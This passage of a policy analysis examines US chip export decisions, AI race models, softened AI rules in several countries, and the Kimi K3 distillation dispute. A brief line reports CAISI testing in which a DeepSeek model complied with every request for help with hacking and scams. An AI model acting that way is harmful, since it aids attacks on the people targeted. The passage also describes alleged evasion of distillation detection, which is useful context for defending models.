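The applications also suggest high demand. If Chinese companies wanted all 3.4 million chips and received the 880,000 that BIS had approved, they would still have wanted about 2.5 million more. If Huawei made 600,000 910Cs, it could probably have sold them all. The approved sales would have started taking customers from Huawei only if it made close to the few million chips that officials estimated. These figures are rough, because companies may have applied for more chips than they needed and Huawei isn't China's only chipmaker, but they show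 that the dependence argument relied on the high estimate of Huawei's output.

Beijing also took steps to protect Chinese chipmakers' market. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should use Chinese chips first for inference. This let China use American chips where its own were weakest while keeping customers for domestic suppliers. An earlier proposal, described in a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), would have required companies to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with every H200, guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers some revenue with each American sale.

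The claim that Chinese developers depend on Nvidia has better support. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, for more than $35 billion. But this dependence had lasted through years of export controls, so the orders are weak evidence that selling H200s was necessary to preserve it. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted advanced AI chips. Export controls may have made that goal more urgent, but selling chips was unlikely to make Beijing give it up.

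### Competition, bargaining and revenue

Diplomatic bargaining explains the H20 reversal better than competition does. Nobody has pointed to a large change in Huawei's position between April and July 2025. But Lutnick said in July that the renewed sales were linked to a deal over rare-earth magnets, according to Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025). China had restricted exports of those magnets, which American manufacturers needed. That month, BIS also dropped licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports to American companies. The dependence argument may still have made the H20 seem like a small concession.

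The evidence that competition influenced policy is stronger for the H200 decision, because officials reportedly examined a particular Huawei system and raised their estimate of the company's output. But that account comes from an unnamed source, who may have wanted to present the decision as a response to Huawei rather than a favour to Nvidia or China. Trump had recently met President Xi Jinping, and Huang had lobbied for months. In Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, Reuters later described the licensing arrangement as negotiated by Washington and Beijing.

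Other decisions suggest that bargaining mattered. Reuters reported in June 2026 that Commerce had held off on restricting exports to DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies because the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The dependence argument might justify selling DeepSeek an older chip, but it doesn't explain holding off on the restrictions, since Commerce could still have licensed such sales with them in place.

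Beijing bargained for chips and then refused most of them. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Beijing might use its stated security concerns about the H20 to press for more advanced chips. Beijing may also have wanted the option to buy American chips when its own supply fell short.

Money mattered more to Nvidia than to the government. At 25%, the government's share of $2.4 billion would be $600 million, a trivial sum in the federal budget. Nvidia stood to regain a market that had provided 13% of its revenue in 2024, according to *Market opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs following a White House meeting*. The government's share probably made the sales easier to defend but is unlikely to have been the main reason for allowing them.

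Nvidia also helped shape the terms. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter told congressional investigators that Kessler had sent him draft security conditions for H200 sales around early 2026. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, which edited them. At Kessler's request, he then explained the companies' position on a call with US agencies. The committee's Republican majority, whose chairman opposed the sales, wrote this summary. If the summary is accurate, officials cared whether Chinese buyers would accept the terms, which fits both the dependence argument and a negotiated deal.

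### From chips to models

Dependence on AI models that run on the developer's servers would give Washington more leverage than dependence on chips. A developer can cut off a hosted model at once, while a chip keeps working after its maker stops selling to the buyer. But that risk also gives customers a stronger reason to keep an alternative ready, especially since the shutdown of Fable 5.

Customers can also switch models more easily than chips. Moving to a Huawei chip may mean rewriting software designed for Nvidia's, while a platform such as OpenRouter lets a developer change models with little work. An American company would therefore have to keep offering a better or cheaper model to retain its customers.

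Selling models may take customers from a foreign competitor sooner than selling chips would. During a chip shortage, Huawei can sell all its chips even if Nvidia sells some too. Moonshot is less likely to have buyers it can't supply, because it can serve another customer by running another copy of its model if it has the computing power. But anyone can download Moonshot's open-weight models, so American sales can't stop people from using them.

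Selling chips adds to the buyer's limited computing power, while selling access to a hosted American model leaves the chips under the American company's control. But customers can distil a competing model from its answers, whereas using an H200 chip doesn't produce another one. Selling Chinese developers access to American models could therefore speed up the industry the policy is supposed to slow down, unless the seller can prevent distillation.

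A government that applied Lutnick's "one step ahead" approach to models would let companies sell China access to a model slightly better than the best Chinese one, but not to their own newest models. Chinese developers release strong models every few months, so officials would have to revise that limit several times a year.

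## Fear of falling behind: rules softened in the United States, Europe, Britain and China

A government may loosen its AI rules because it fears falling behind, even if no foreign product has made those rules useless. Models of technology races help explain when governments are tempted to do this and why it can leave every country worse off. Between 2023 and 2026, the United States, the European Union, Britain and China all softened or delayed AI rules amid worries about competitiveness. Most of these rules did not limit frontier models, and no particular foreign release clearly caused the changes.

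### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

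A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the cut gains it εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds risk, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

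s = µ / (en),

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners.

Information about capabilities also tends to make the race more dangerous. The table below applies the model's formulas to µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
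|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team has a reason to drop precautions if it knows it is weak, or if it leads and knows a rival is close. However, adding teams makes the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak team is then less likely to win. It can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own when enmity between them is low and risk-taking matters a lot.

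The case in which all teams know each other's capabilities is closest to the argument about foreign models. If the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, which falls to 0.2 if a rival narrows the gap to 0.2. A strong foreign release would therefore put pressure on the leader to take fewer precautions, even if it stayed ahead.

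The model has only one prize and one winner, whereas several AI companies can sell to the same customers. In the model, each team chooses its level of safety once, there is no regulator, and taking fewer precautions always makes a team faster. Applying it to governments also requires assuming that national rules determine how careful companies are. The conclusion about enmity is probably the most useful one for policy, since it depends on what officials believe about losing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control of an AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

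### Where the harm falls

In that model, a disaster is equally bad for everyone. A government's choice can change if most of the harm falls on its own country.

Suppose two governments, A and B, each limit their own companies' models. A government that loosens its limits alone takes customers worth 4 from the other, but no customers move if both loosen. Each loosening also causes expected harm of 6, for example through cyberattacks. In the table, the first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

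| A's choice | B's choice | Countries share the harm equally | Harm stays in the country that loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Loosen | Keep | 1, −7 | −2, −4 |
| Keep | Loosen | −7, 1 | −4, −2 |
| Loosen | Loosen | −6, −6 | −6, −6 |

If the countries share the harm, A does better by loosening its limit, whether or not B loosens too. A gets 1 instead of 0 if B keeps its limit, and −6 instead of −7 if B loosens. The same is true for B, so both loosen and each loses 6, although neither would have lost anything if both had kept their limits. If the harm stays in the country that loosens, each country does better by keeping its limit, whatever the other does.

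In general, loosening is tempting when

g > ah,

where g is the value of the customers gained, h is the total harm and a is the share of the harm that falls at home. With these numbers, it is tempting as long as less than two thirds of the harm falls at home.

Cyberattacks fall between the two cases. Criminals can use an American model against a bank in any country, but American banks and software companies are obvious targets, so the United States would bear much of the harm from a careless release. The availability of foreign models also reduces h, so it can justify loosening rules even without a race.

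In the first case, both governments would gain from an agreement to keep their limits if each could check that the other was complying. Without an agreement, if only one government keeps its limit, it gets the worst result in the table, which is why officials find the argument about China hard to dismiss.

### When slowing a race helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found that regulating a race helps only under certain conditions. Their simulated developers tend to copy whichever strategy pays best. Unsafe developers work v times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability p. If the race is short and the final prize matters much more than income along the way, developers are better off when all are safe than when all are unsafe if

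p > 1 − 1/v.

This is because unsafe developers finish v times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. An unsafe developer racing against a safe one also wins the whole prize instead of sharing it, which makes unsafe development more attractive. Safe development therefore tends to spread only if

p > 1 − 1/(3v).

Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If the risk of a setback is above 78%, developers choose safety without being told to. If it is below 33%, they are better off taking the risk, and a rule against it does harm. Between 33% and 78%, they take the risk even though they would all be better off if everyone chose safety, so regulation helps. More competitors widen this range.

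In a long race, developers may instead be more cautious than is good for them, because the prize is so distant that they mostly care about income along the way. Encouraging them to take risks would then improve their average payoff.

These results don't support a general case for or against loosening restrictions. The thresholds probably understate the need for regulation, because the model measures welfare only by the developers' own payoffs. Han and colleagues considered setbacks that spread to other developers, but a cyberattack also harms people who aren't in the race. If welfare included that harm, safety would be worthwhile at risks well below 33%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of p for a real frontier model, so a government can't tell which range it is in.

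*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race by pairing participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it also raised their own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

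The two researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In an unplanned analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and also when they were behind.

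The opponent's last move had a much more robust effect than race position, whose effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The players were individuals playing for small stakes, whereas a government has advisers, voters and companies to answer to. The experiment makes it plausible that people respond more to a rival's risk-taking than to the size of the risk, but it is weak evidence about how governments behave.

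### The American draft of May 2026

On 21 May 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI about three hours before the ceremony (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). The draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a new model. It responded to worries about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Those worries had led Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve to call an urgent meeting with bank executives in April.

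Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", as Freifeld, Godoy and colleagues reported for Reuters. He also said the order "could have been a blocker", according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

The review in the draft order was voluntary, although The Next Web described it as mandatory and The Record referred to a "previously mandated 90 days". The leaked text, which appears in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, calls for a "voluntary framework" and rules out mandatory licensing in the same words as the order Trump later signed. Sources had also told Reuters and CyberScoop that the draft was voluntary, as reported in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*.

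The confusion may come from earlier stages of the debate. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had publicly compared the planned system to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Tom's Hardware mentions an early, unsigned draft that would have made the review mandatory. A source told Axios that some people had pushed for a mandatory review and that David Sacks had secured a voluntary one (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Since the review was already voluntary in the draft of 21 May, Sacks must have secured the voluntary review earlier or defended it against a late attempt to reverse it.

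Trump signed the revised text on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. The section on frontier models had barely changed, apart from the cut from 90 days to 30 and the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the officials to consult on the framework. The leaked draft contained no formal power to evaluate models and no reporting duties for developers, although The Next Web reported that the revision had removed such a power and softened such duties.

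The order therefore loosened very little. The draft would already have let a company offer its model for only two weeks, or not offer it at all. The lower maximum still matters because officials can more easily press a company to accept a period that the President has endorsed. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss risks if it is too short or if major developers decline to take part.

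### Why Trump changed the draft

Trump cited competition with China as his reason for backing off the AI executive order. Sacks had just made the same argument to him in a call, reportedly saying that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, slow American companies and give China the lead. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies were developing their own advanced models, made similar calls, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

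Not everyone in the industry agreed that the review endangered America's lead. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they supported it, though delays would have hurt them most because they had some of the most capable models and would have submitted to the review most often. They may have preferred an agreed procedure to the improvised restrictions that the White House was already placing on Mythos. Sacks himself had reportedly said earlier that week that he wouldn't oppose a voluntary framework.

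News reports offered several other explanations. Some of Nextgov's sources said that chief executives invited to the ceremony couldn't attend, which could explain a postponement but not why the review became shorter. A source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said that Trump "just hates regulation". He probably does dislike it, and the White House later said that overseeing AI models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. But if that were the whole reason, he probably wouldn't have signed nearly the same text 12 days later.

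Federal agencies also disagreed over who would test the models. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its leading role, while the intelligence agencies wanted responsibility too. This dispute may help explain why the White House had already postponed the signing several times, as Gold and Holmes (2026) reported in *White House postpones executive order on AI*. It may also explain why the final text mentions the Commerce Secretary, although the National Security Agency still decided which models the framework would cover. The dispute doesn't explain why the review was shortened.

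The length of the review looks most like the result of bargaining with companies. Gold and Holmes report that some companies wanted 14 days instead of 90, and the final figure was 30. A shorter review lets a company earn money sooner, whether or not it has Chinese competitors. But even Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, acknowledge that a 90-day review would have been a real disadvantage in a close race. The argument about competition probably persuaded Trump to stop the signing, while the companies' wishes helped determine what he signed instead.

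The cancellation is hard to explain as an attempt to please voters. More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks and so had an interest in the result, 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing.

Trump did not name a Chinese model in his remarks. Sacks came closer when he told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). He used this forecast to argue for strengthening American computer systems instead of restricting American companies. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 the month before, but some foreign release usually preceded decisions like this one, and CAISI had just judged DeepSeek's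 latest model to be well behind the leading American ones.

Trump was also defending a lead, whereas players in the experiment took more risks when they were behind. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader cuts its precautions only if its lead is small enough. So Trump's argument makes sense if he thought the lead was fragile or that a 90-day review would use up much of it, but he gave no estimate of either.

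President Biden's 2023 executive order was much stricter than the 2026 order, which only invites developers to cooperate. Biden's order required developers of sufficiently capable models to share safety test results with the government before public release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. DeepSeek's R1, published the same day, can't have been the reason, because Trump had already pledged to undo Biden's AI rules.

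Trump kept citing competition as a reason to resist new rules. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he rejected calls from leading AI executives for a coordinated slowdown. A draft order to create a self-regulatory body for frontier developers had also stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

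### Europe's postponed duties

In July 2026 the European Union postponed a large part of its AI Act, but not the part that applies to frontier models. The Act regulates some systems by their use. Its "high-risk" category includes software that screens job applicants or helps banks decide who gets credit, and AI in products such as medical devices.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, delayed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also tightened some rules by adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

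The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Developers have had to document these models since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. It can demand information, evaluate a model and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

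Fear of falling behind was part of the case for the Omnibus. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of a wider effort to simplify regulation and make European companies more competitive. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were late, which explains the new dates better than competition does. Under the old dates, companies would have had to meet requirements before anyone had settled the details. European worries about competitiveness were also older than DeepSeek's R1. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had published a well-known report on them in September 2024.

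Competition came closer to weakening the frontier rules in the EU's AI Act in November 2023, while the Act was still a draft. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models underlying many AI products and proposed codes of conduct instead. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were trying to catch up with American companies such as OpenAI, which had released GPT-4 eight months earlier. The final Act kept binding rules, though it exempted open-source models from some of them unless the models posed systemic risks.

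### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. After Labour won, the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, said the government would seek to establish appropriate legislation. The government had not introduced a frontier AI bill by September 2026, when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law.

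The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration, and that they worried regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June 2025 ministers were reportedly planning a broader bill that also covered copyright, which meant a further delay. Copyright was itself difficult because musicians, publishers and other rights holders were fighting the government over the use of their work to train AI.

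In Britain, the government failed to introduce a restriction on frontier models that it had promised, rather than loosening an existing one. The competition was mainly for investment. Britain's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, and ministers were more worried about companies expanding elsewhere than about a Chinese model overtaking a British one.

R1 appeared a month before the Guardian's report, but it cannot explain the original delay, because the newspaper's sources said the bill had been due before Christmas 2024. Trump's election in November and the reason the sources gave both fit the timing better.

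### China's rules on generative AI

China softened its rules on generative AI within three months of proposing them. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft in April 2023 and issued the final measures in July with six other government bodies, including those responsible for economic planning and science. The table shows some of the main changes.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 measures |
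|---|---|---|
| Research | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the developer doesn't offer the service to the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Providers had to guarantee that it was truthful, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Prohibited output | Providers had to retrain the model within three months to prevent a recurrence | Providers must correct the problem, with no three-month deadline |
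| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan under the rules themselves | No separate fine; other laws set the penalties |

The change in the rule on training data was especially useful to developers, because no company could guarantee that billions of web pages were accurate, but it could show that it had tried to improve its data. The government kept its most important political controls. Services still had to uphold "core socialist values", and those able to influence public opinion needed security assessments.

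These rules governed what Chinese companies could offer the Chinese public. They applied to ordinary chatbots as well as the most capable models, and they mostly concerned information rather than hacking or other dangerous abilities. But because research was exempt, companies could develop frontier models without first solving every problem with their public services.

OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 before the April draft. The releases showed Chinese officials how far behind domestic companies were and helped prompt the regulation. Because they came before both the strict draft and the softer measures, they can't by themselves explain the softening. Between April and July, Chinese companies and scholars criticised the draft, the economy recovered more slowly than officials had hoped, and bodies with an interest in economic growth joined the regulator in issuing the rules. Concern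 about falling behind American companies probably made officials more receptive to the criticism.

Restricting open-weight releases would be a different kind of policy, and Beijing may have a legal basis for it. Since 2020 China's list of technologies that need an export licence has included some AI techniques, such as those behind personalised recommendations. But the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supported open-source AI and called for projects with international influence. Open weights help Chinese developers win foreign users who might not trust a service run from China. A government afraid of falling behind would have reason to keep that advantage. It might worry more about giving its companies' work away if it thought they were ahead.

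## When a foreign release brings tighter limits: Kimi K3 and after

After Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, American officials talked more about restricting Chinese companies than about relaxing limits on American ones. They dropped the harshest ideas within weeks. In November the Commerce Department restricted how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad, but a scandal at Nvidia explains the timing at least as well as Kimi K3 does. The government also kept its informal influence over the release of American frontier models.

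### How a rival's success can justify limits

A strong foreign model makes limits on access to American models look pointless only if the developer could have built it without American help. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on an American model's answers, restricting access to that model might slow Moonshot's next release. If it trained K3 on American chips, the US government can try to cut off Moonshot's supply of them. The government may also want to restrict K3's use in the United States if the model is good enough at hacking to be dangerous.

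Measures against distillation mainly affect foreigners who use American models, and chip controls affect foreign developers and the data centres that serve them. A ban on Chinese models would affect the American companies that run them. The US government could impose all three and still let OpenAI release a new model to the American public on the day it was ready. So a foreign release can lead to both tighter policy towards the rival and looser policy at home.

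Distillation does reduce what a release delay costs, because the rival may have to wait too. If the government delays an American model by 30 days and the rival loses a fraction f of a day for each day of delay, the American lead shrinks by

30 × (1 − f) days.

If f is one third, the lead shrinks by 20 days. But distillation is a better reason to police accounts than to delay a release, because a delay affects every customer, while closing suspicious accounts affects few honest customers.

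Distilled copies may also be less safe than the originals. In an April memo, three months before K3, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios wrote that distillation let foreign developers deliberately strip out security protections, according to *White House accuses China of copying* (2026), a reposted CNN story. The administration planned to share information about distillation campaigns with American AI companies.

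### The accusations against Moonshot

On 21 July, five days after the launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. He told Fox Business that the authorities were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot by name on X, but announced no penalty. He wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable while developing K3, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*.

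The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "entirely unfounded", while Sarah Heck, an Anthropic executive, said that Chinese theft of American models created serious security risks (The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*). China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the charge, but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). Moonshot and Nvidia did not at first respond to requests for comment (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that month that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

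*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported researchers' complaints that the government had offered no evidence of distillation. The dates also make it unlikely that Fable was K3's main source. Anthropic had sold Fable 5 to the public for four days in June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of public access before it launched K3. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported that some industry experts raised the same doubt. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, which takes much less time than the first. It could also have used older models, since Anthropic had earlier accused it of running more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts.

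Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had a commercial reason to blame distillation but wrote that it could not explain away K3's performance. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites Ball and the researcher Nathan Lambert, who also thought people overstated the effect of distillation. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's.

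Better evidence that distillation matters came later. In September Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. According to The Business Times, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters in November that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company, and that it had started to distil models from Google and Meta instead. This suggests that distillation had been useful to Moonshot, though the account rests on one unnamed source. The reported switch also shows the weakness of leaving the problem to individual companies, because a developer that loses access to one model can turn to another.

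The administration was careful not to condemn all distillation. American companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation played "a vital role" in open innovation. He objected to covert copying on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that this distinction could let the government punish Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models in general. Bessent made the same point more bluntly, writing that "open source is not open season on American IP".

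### Whether to restrict Chinese models

Some officials had wanted to restrict Chinese models long before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several attempts in 2025, all of which officials blocked because they worried about stifling innovation. One of those officials, Sriram Krishnan, had left the White House by July 2026. By then, the officials most concerned with national security had become more vocal, and K3 gave them a new reason to seek restrictions.

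White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick debated the options for several weeks, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The table lists the main proposals from both years.

| Measure | When officials considered it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
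| Warn companies about the security of Chinese models | 2025 | Dropped |
| Let companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | 2025 | Dropped |
| Use supply-chain powers against Chinese open models | 2025 | Dropped after draft rules circulated |
| Put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies | 2025 and 2026 | Shelved |
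| Impose financial sanctions | 2026 | Shelved |
| Ban American cloud companies from doing business with the developers | 2026 | Shelved |

Officials would have found it hard to stop Americans from using K3. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, and from then on developers anywhere could copy and modify the model (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Axios says that the Entity List would effectively cut off American access, but Z.ai was already on the list when American companies began using GLM-5.2. The list mainly stops Americans from supplying a foreign company, which is different from downloading a file that the company has given away.

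Sanctions might have done more, because of a term in K3's licence. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Sanctions prohibiting dealings with Moonshot would probably have prevented a large American cloud company from making that agreement. Smaller companies running K3 on their own computers would have been much harder to stop.

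Ball and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, disagreed over a less formal approach. Ball wrote that the administration's best move would be to "create large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open models. For example, the Federal Reserve could publish a bulletin saying that such models might contain backdoors. Banks would then avoid them without a ban, because no bank wants to explain to its regulator why it ignored the warning. After an outcry, Ball said he had been predicting this policy, not recommending it, according to News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026).

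Sacks called the "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" unacceptable and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Ball answered that several federal departments had already blocked their employees from using Chinese AI, and that this had sent regulated companies a message. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, replied that the restrictions on DeepSeek came from an act of Congress (The Western Journal's *Pentagon Official Calls Ex-White House AI Architect 'Village Idiot'*).

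Both camps had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models and would gain if customers lost a cheap alternative. According to the New York Times report, the two companies pushed for restrictions on national-security grounds, although Brockman said he had not discussed a ban with the administration. Executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against a ban. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and the other three feared that a ban would lock in OpenAI's and Anthropic's position. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models in his first post on X, on 24 July, and an alliance that Nvidia had launched for open security tools grew to more than 230 members.

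The administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American open models more competitive. Industry officials expected no hard measures before Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit in September. The administration had already held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List to avoid provoking Beijing, so diplomacy may have mattered as much as lobbying.

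The safety case for restricting K3 was mixed. British and American testers had found it well behind the leading models at hacking. But Chinese models tend to refuse fewer dangerous requests. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Just Security therefore proposed that the government test Chinese models quickly, publish the results and use them to set mandatory standards for all models. The government could then impose restrictions where the evidence supported them. This would take longer than a ban, but it would also cover dangerous American open models.

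### Kimi K3 as an argument for lighter rules at home

Sacks also used K3 to argue against domestic regulation, saying that it showed "how you lose the AI race". His warning was one of several competing explanations, as people mostly took K3 as proof of what they already believed. According to *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026), the investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy, and the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned the trillion dollars that American companies were spending.

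The argument for lighter rules doesn't seem to have led the administration to remove any existing limit on American models. The most important relaxation of the summer came on 8 July, eight days before K3, when the administration let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 to the general public. Early in August, the administration reportedly finished the framework for reviewing new models that the June executive order had called for. If K3 had convinced officials that reviews were too burdensome, this would have been an obvious time to delay or abandon them.

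Competition may have influenced the framework's treatment of open models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the text explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. This protects American companies that want to compete with Moonshot and Z.ai by publishing their own weights. It also protects Chinese developers, who make most of the best open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models".

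The exemption did not loosen any restrictions, because the government had not previously restricted open models in this way. But it left developers of closed American models under pressure to let officials test them before release, while Moonshot could publish a similar model without consulting the US government. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models because it relied on cooperation. He is right, but an American company whose release is delayed a month by a review will still compare itself with Moonshot.

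### Limits on American models after July

By July, officials were reportedly dictating which customers got new models first, but accounts differ on how much control they had over GPT-5.6. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who its partners were, which doesn't necessarily mean officials could veto them, whereas PYMNTS said the administration had approved them. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited release, he called it "bad news" and said the company was working with the government towards general availability. This suggests OpenAI did not feel free to release the model more widely without the government's agreement.

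The framework did little to clarify the government's powers, because the White House decided not to publish it. Conner wrote in Lawfare in October that it was unclear which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. He called the system "de facto" licensing. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approved.

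Calling the framework licensing captures the pressure on companies but overstates its legal force. A company that released a model without permission would break a licensing law, whereas under the framework it would risk a response such as another export-control order, which a court might strike down. That risk is hard to estimate, and a company that expects to need officials' goodwill for its next model has a reason to cooperate even if it thinks it would win in court.

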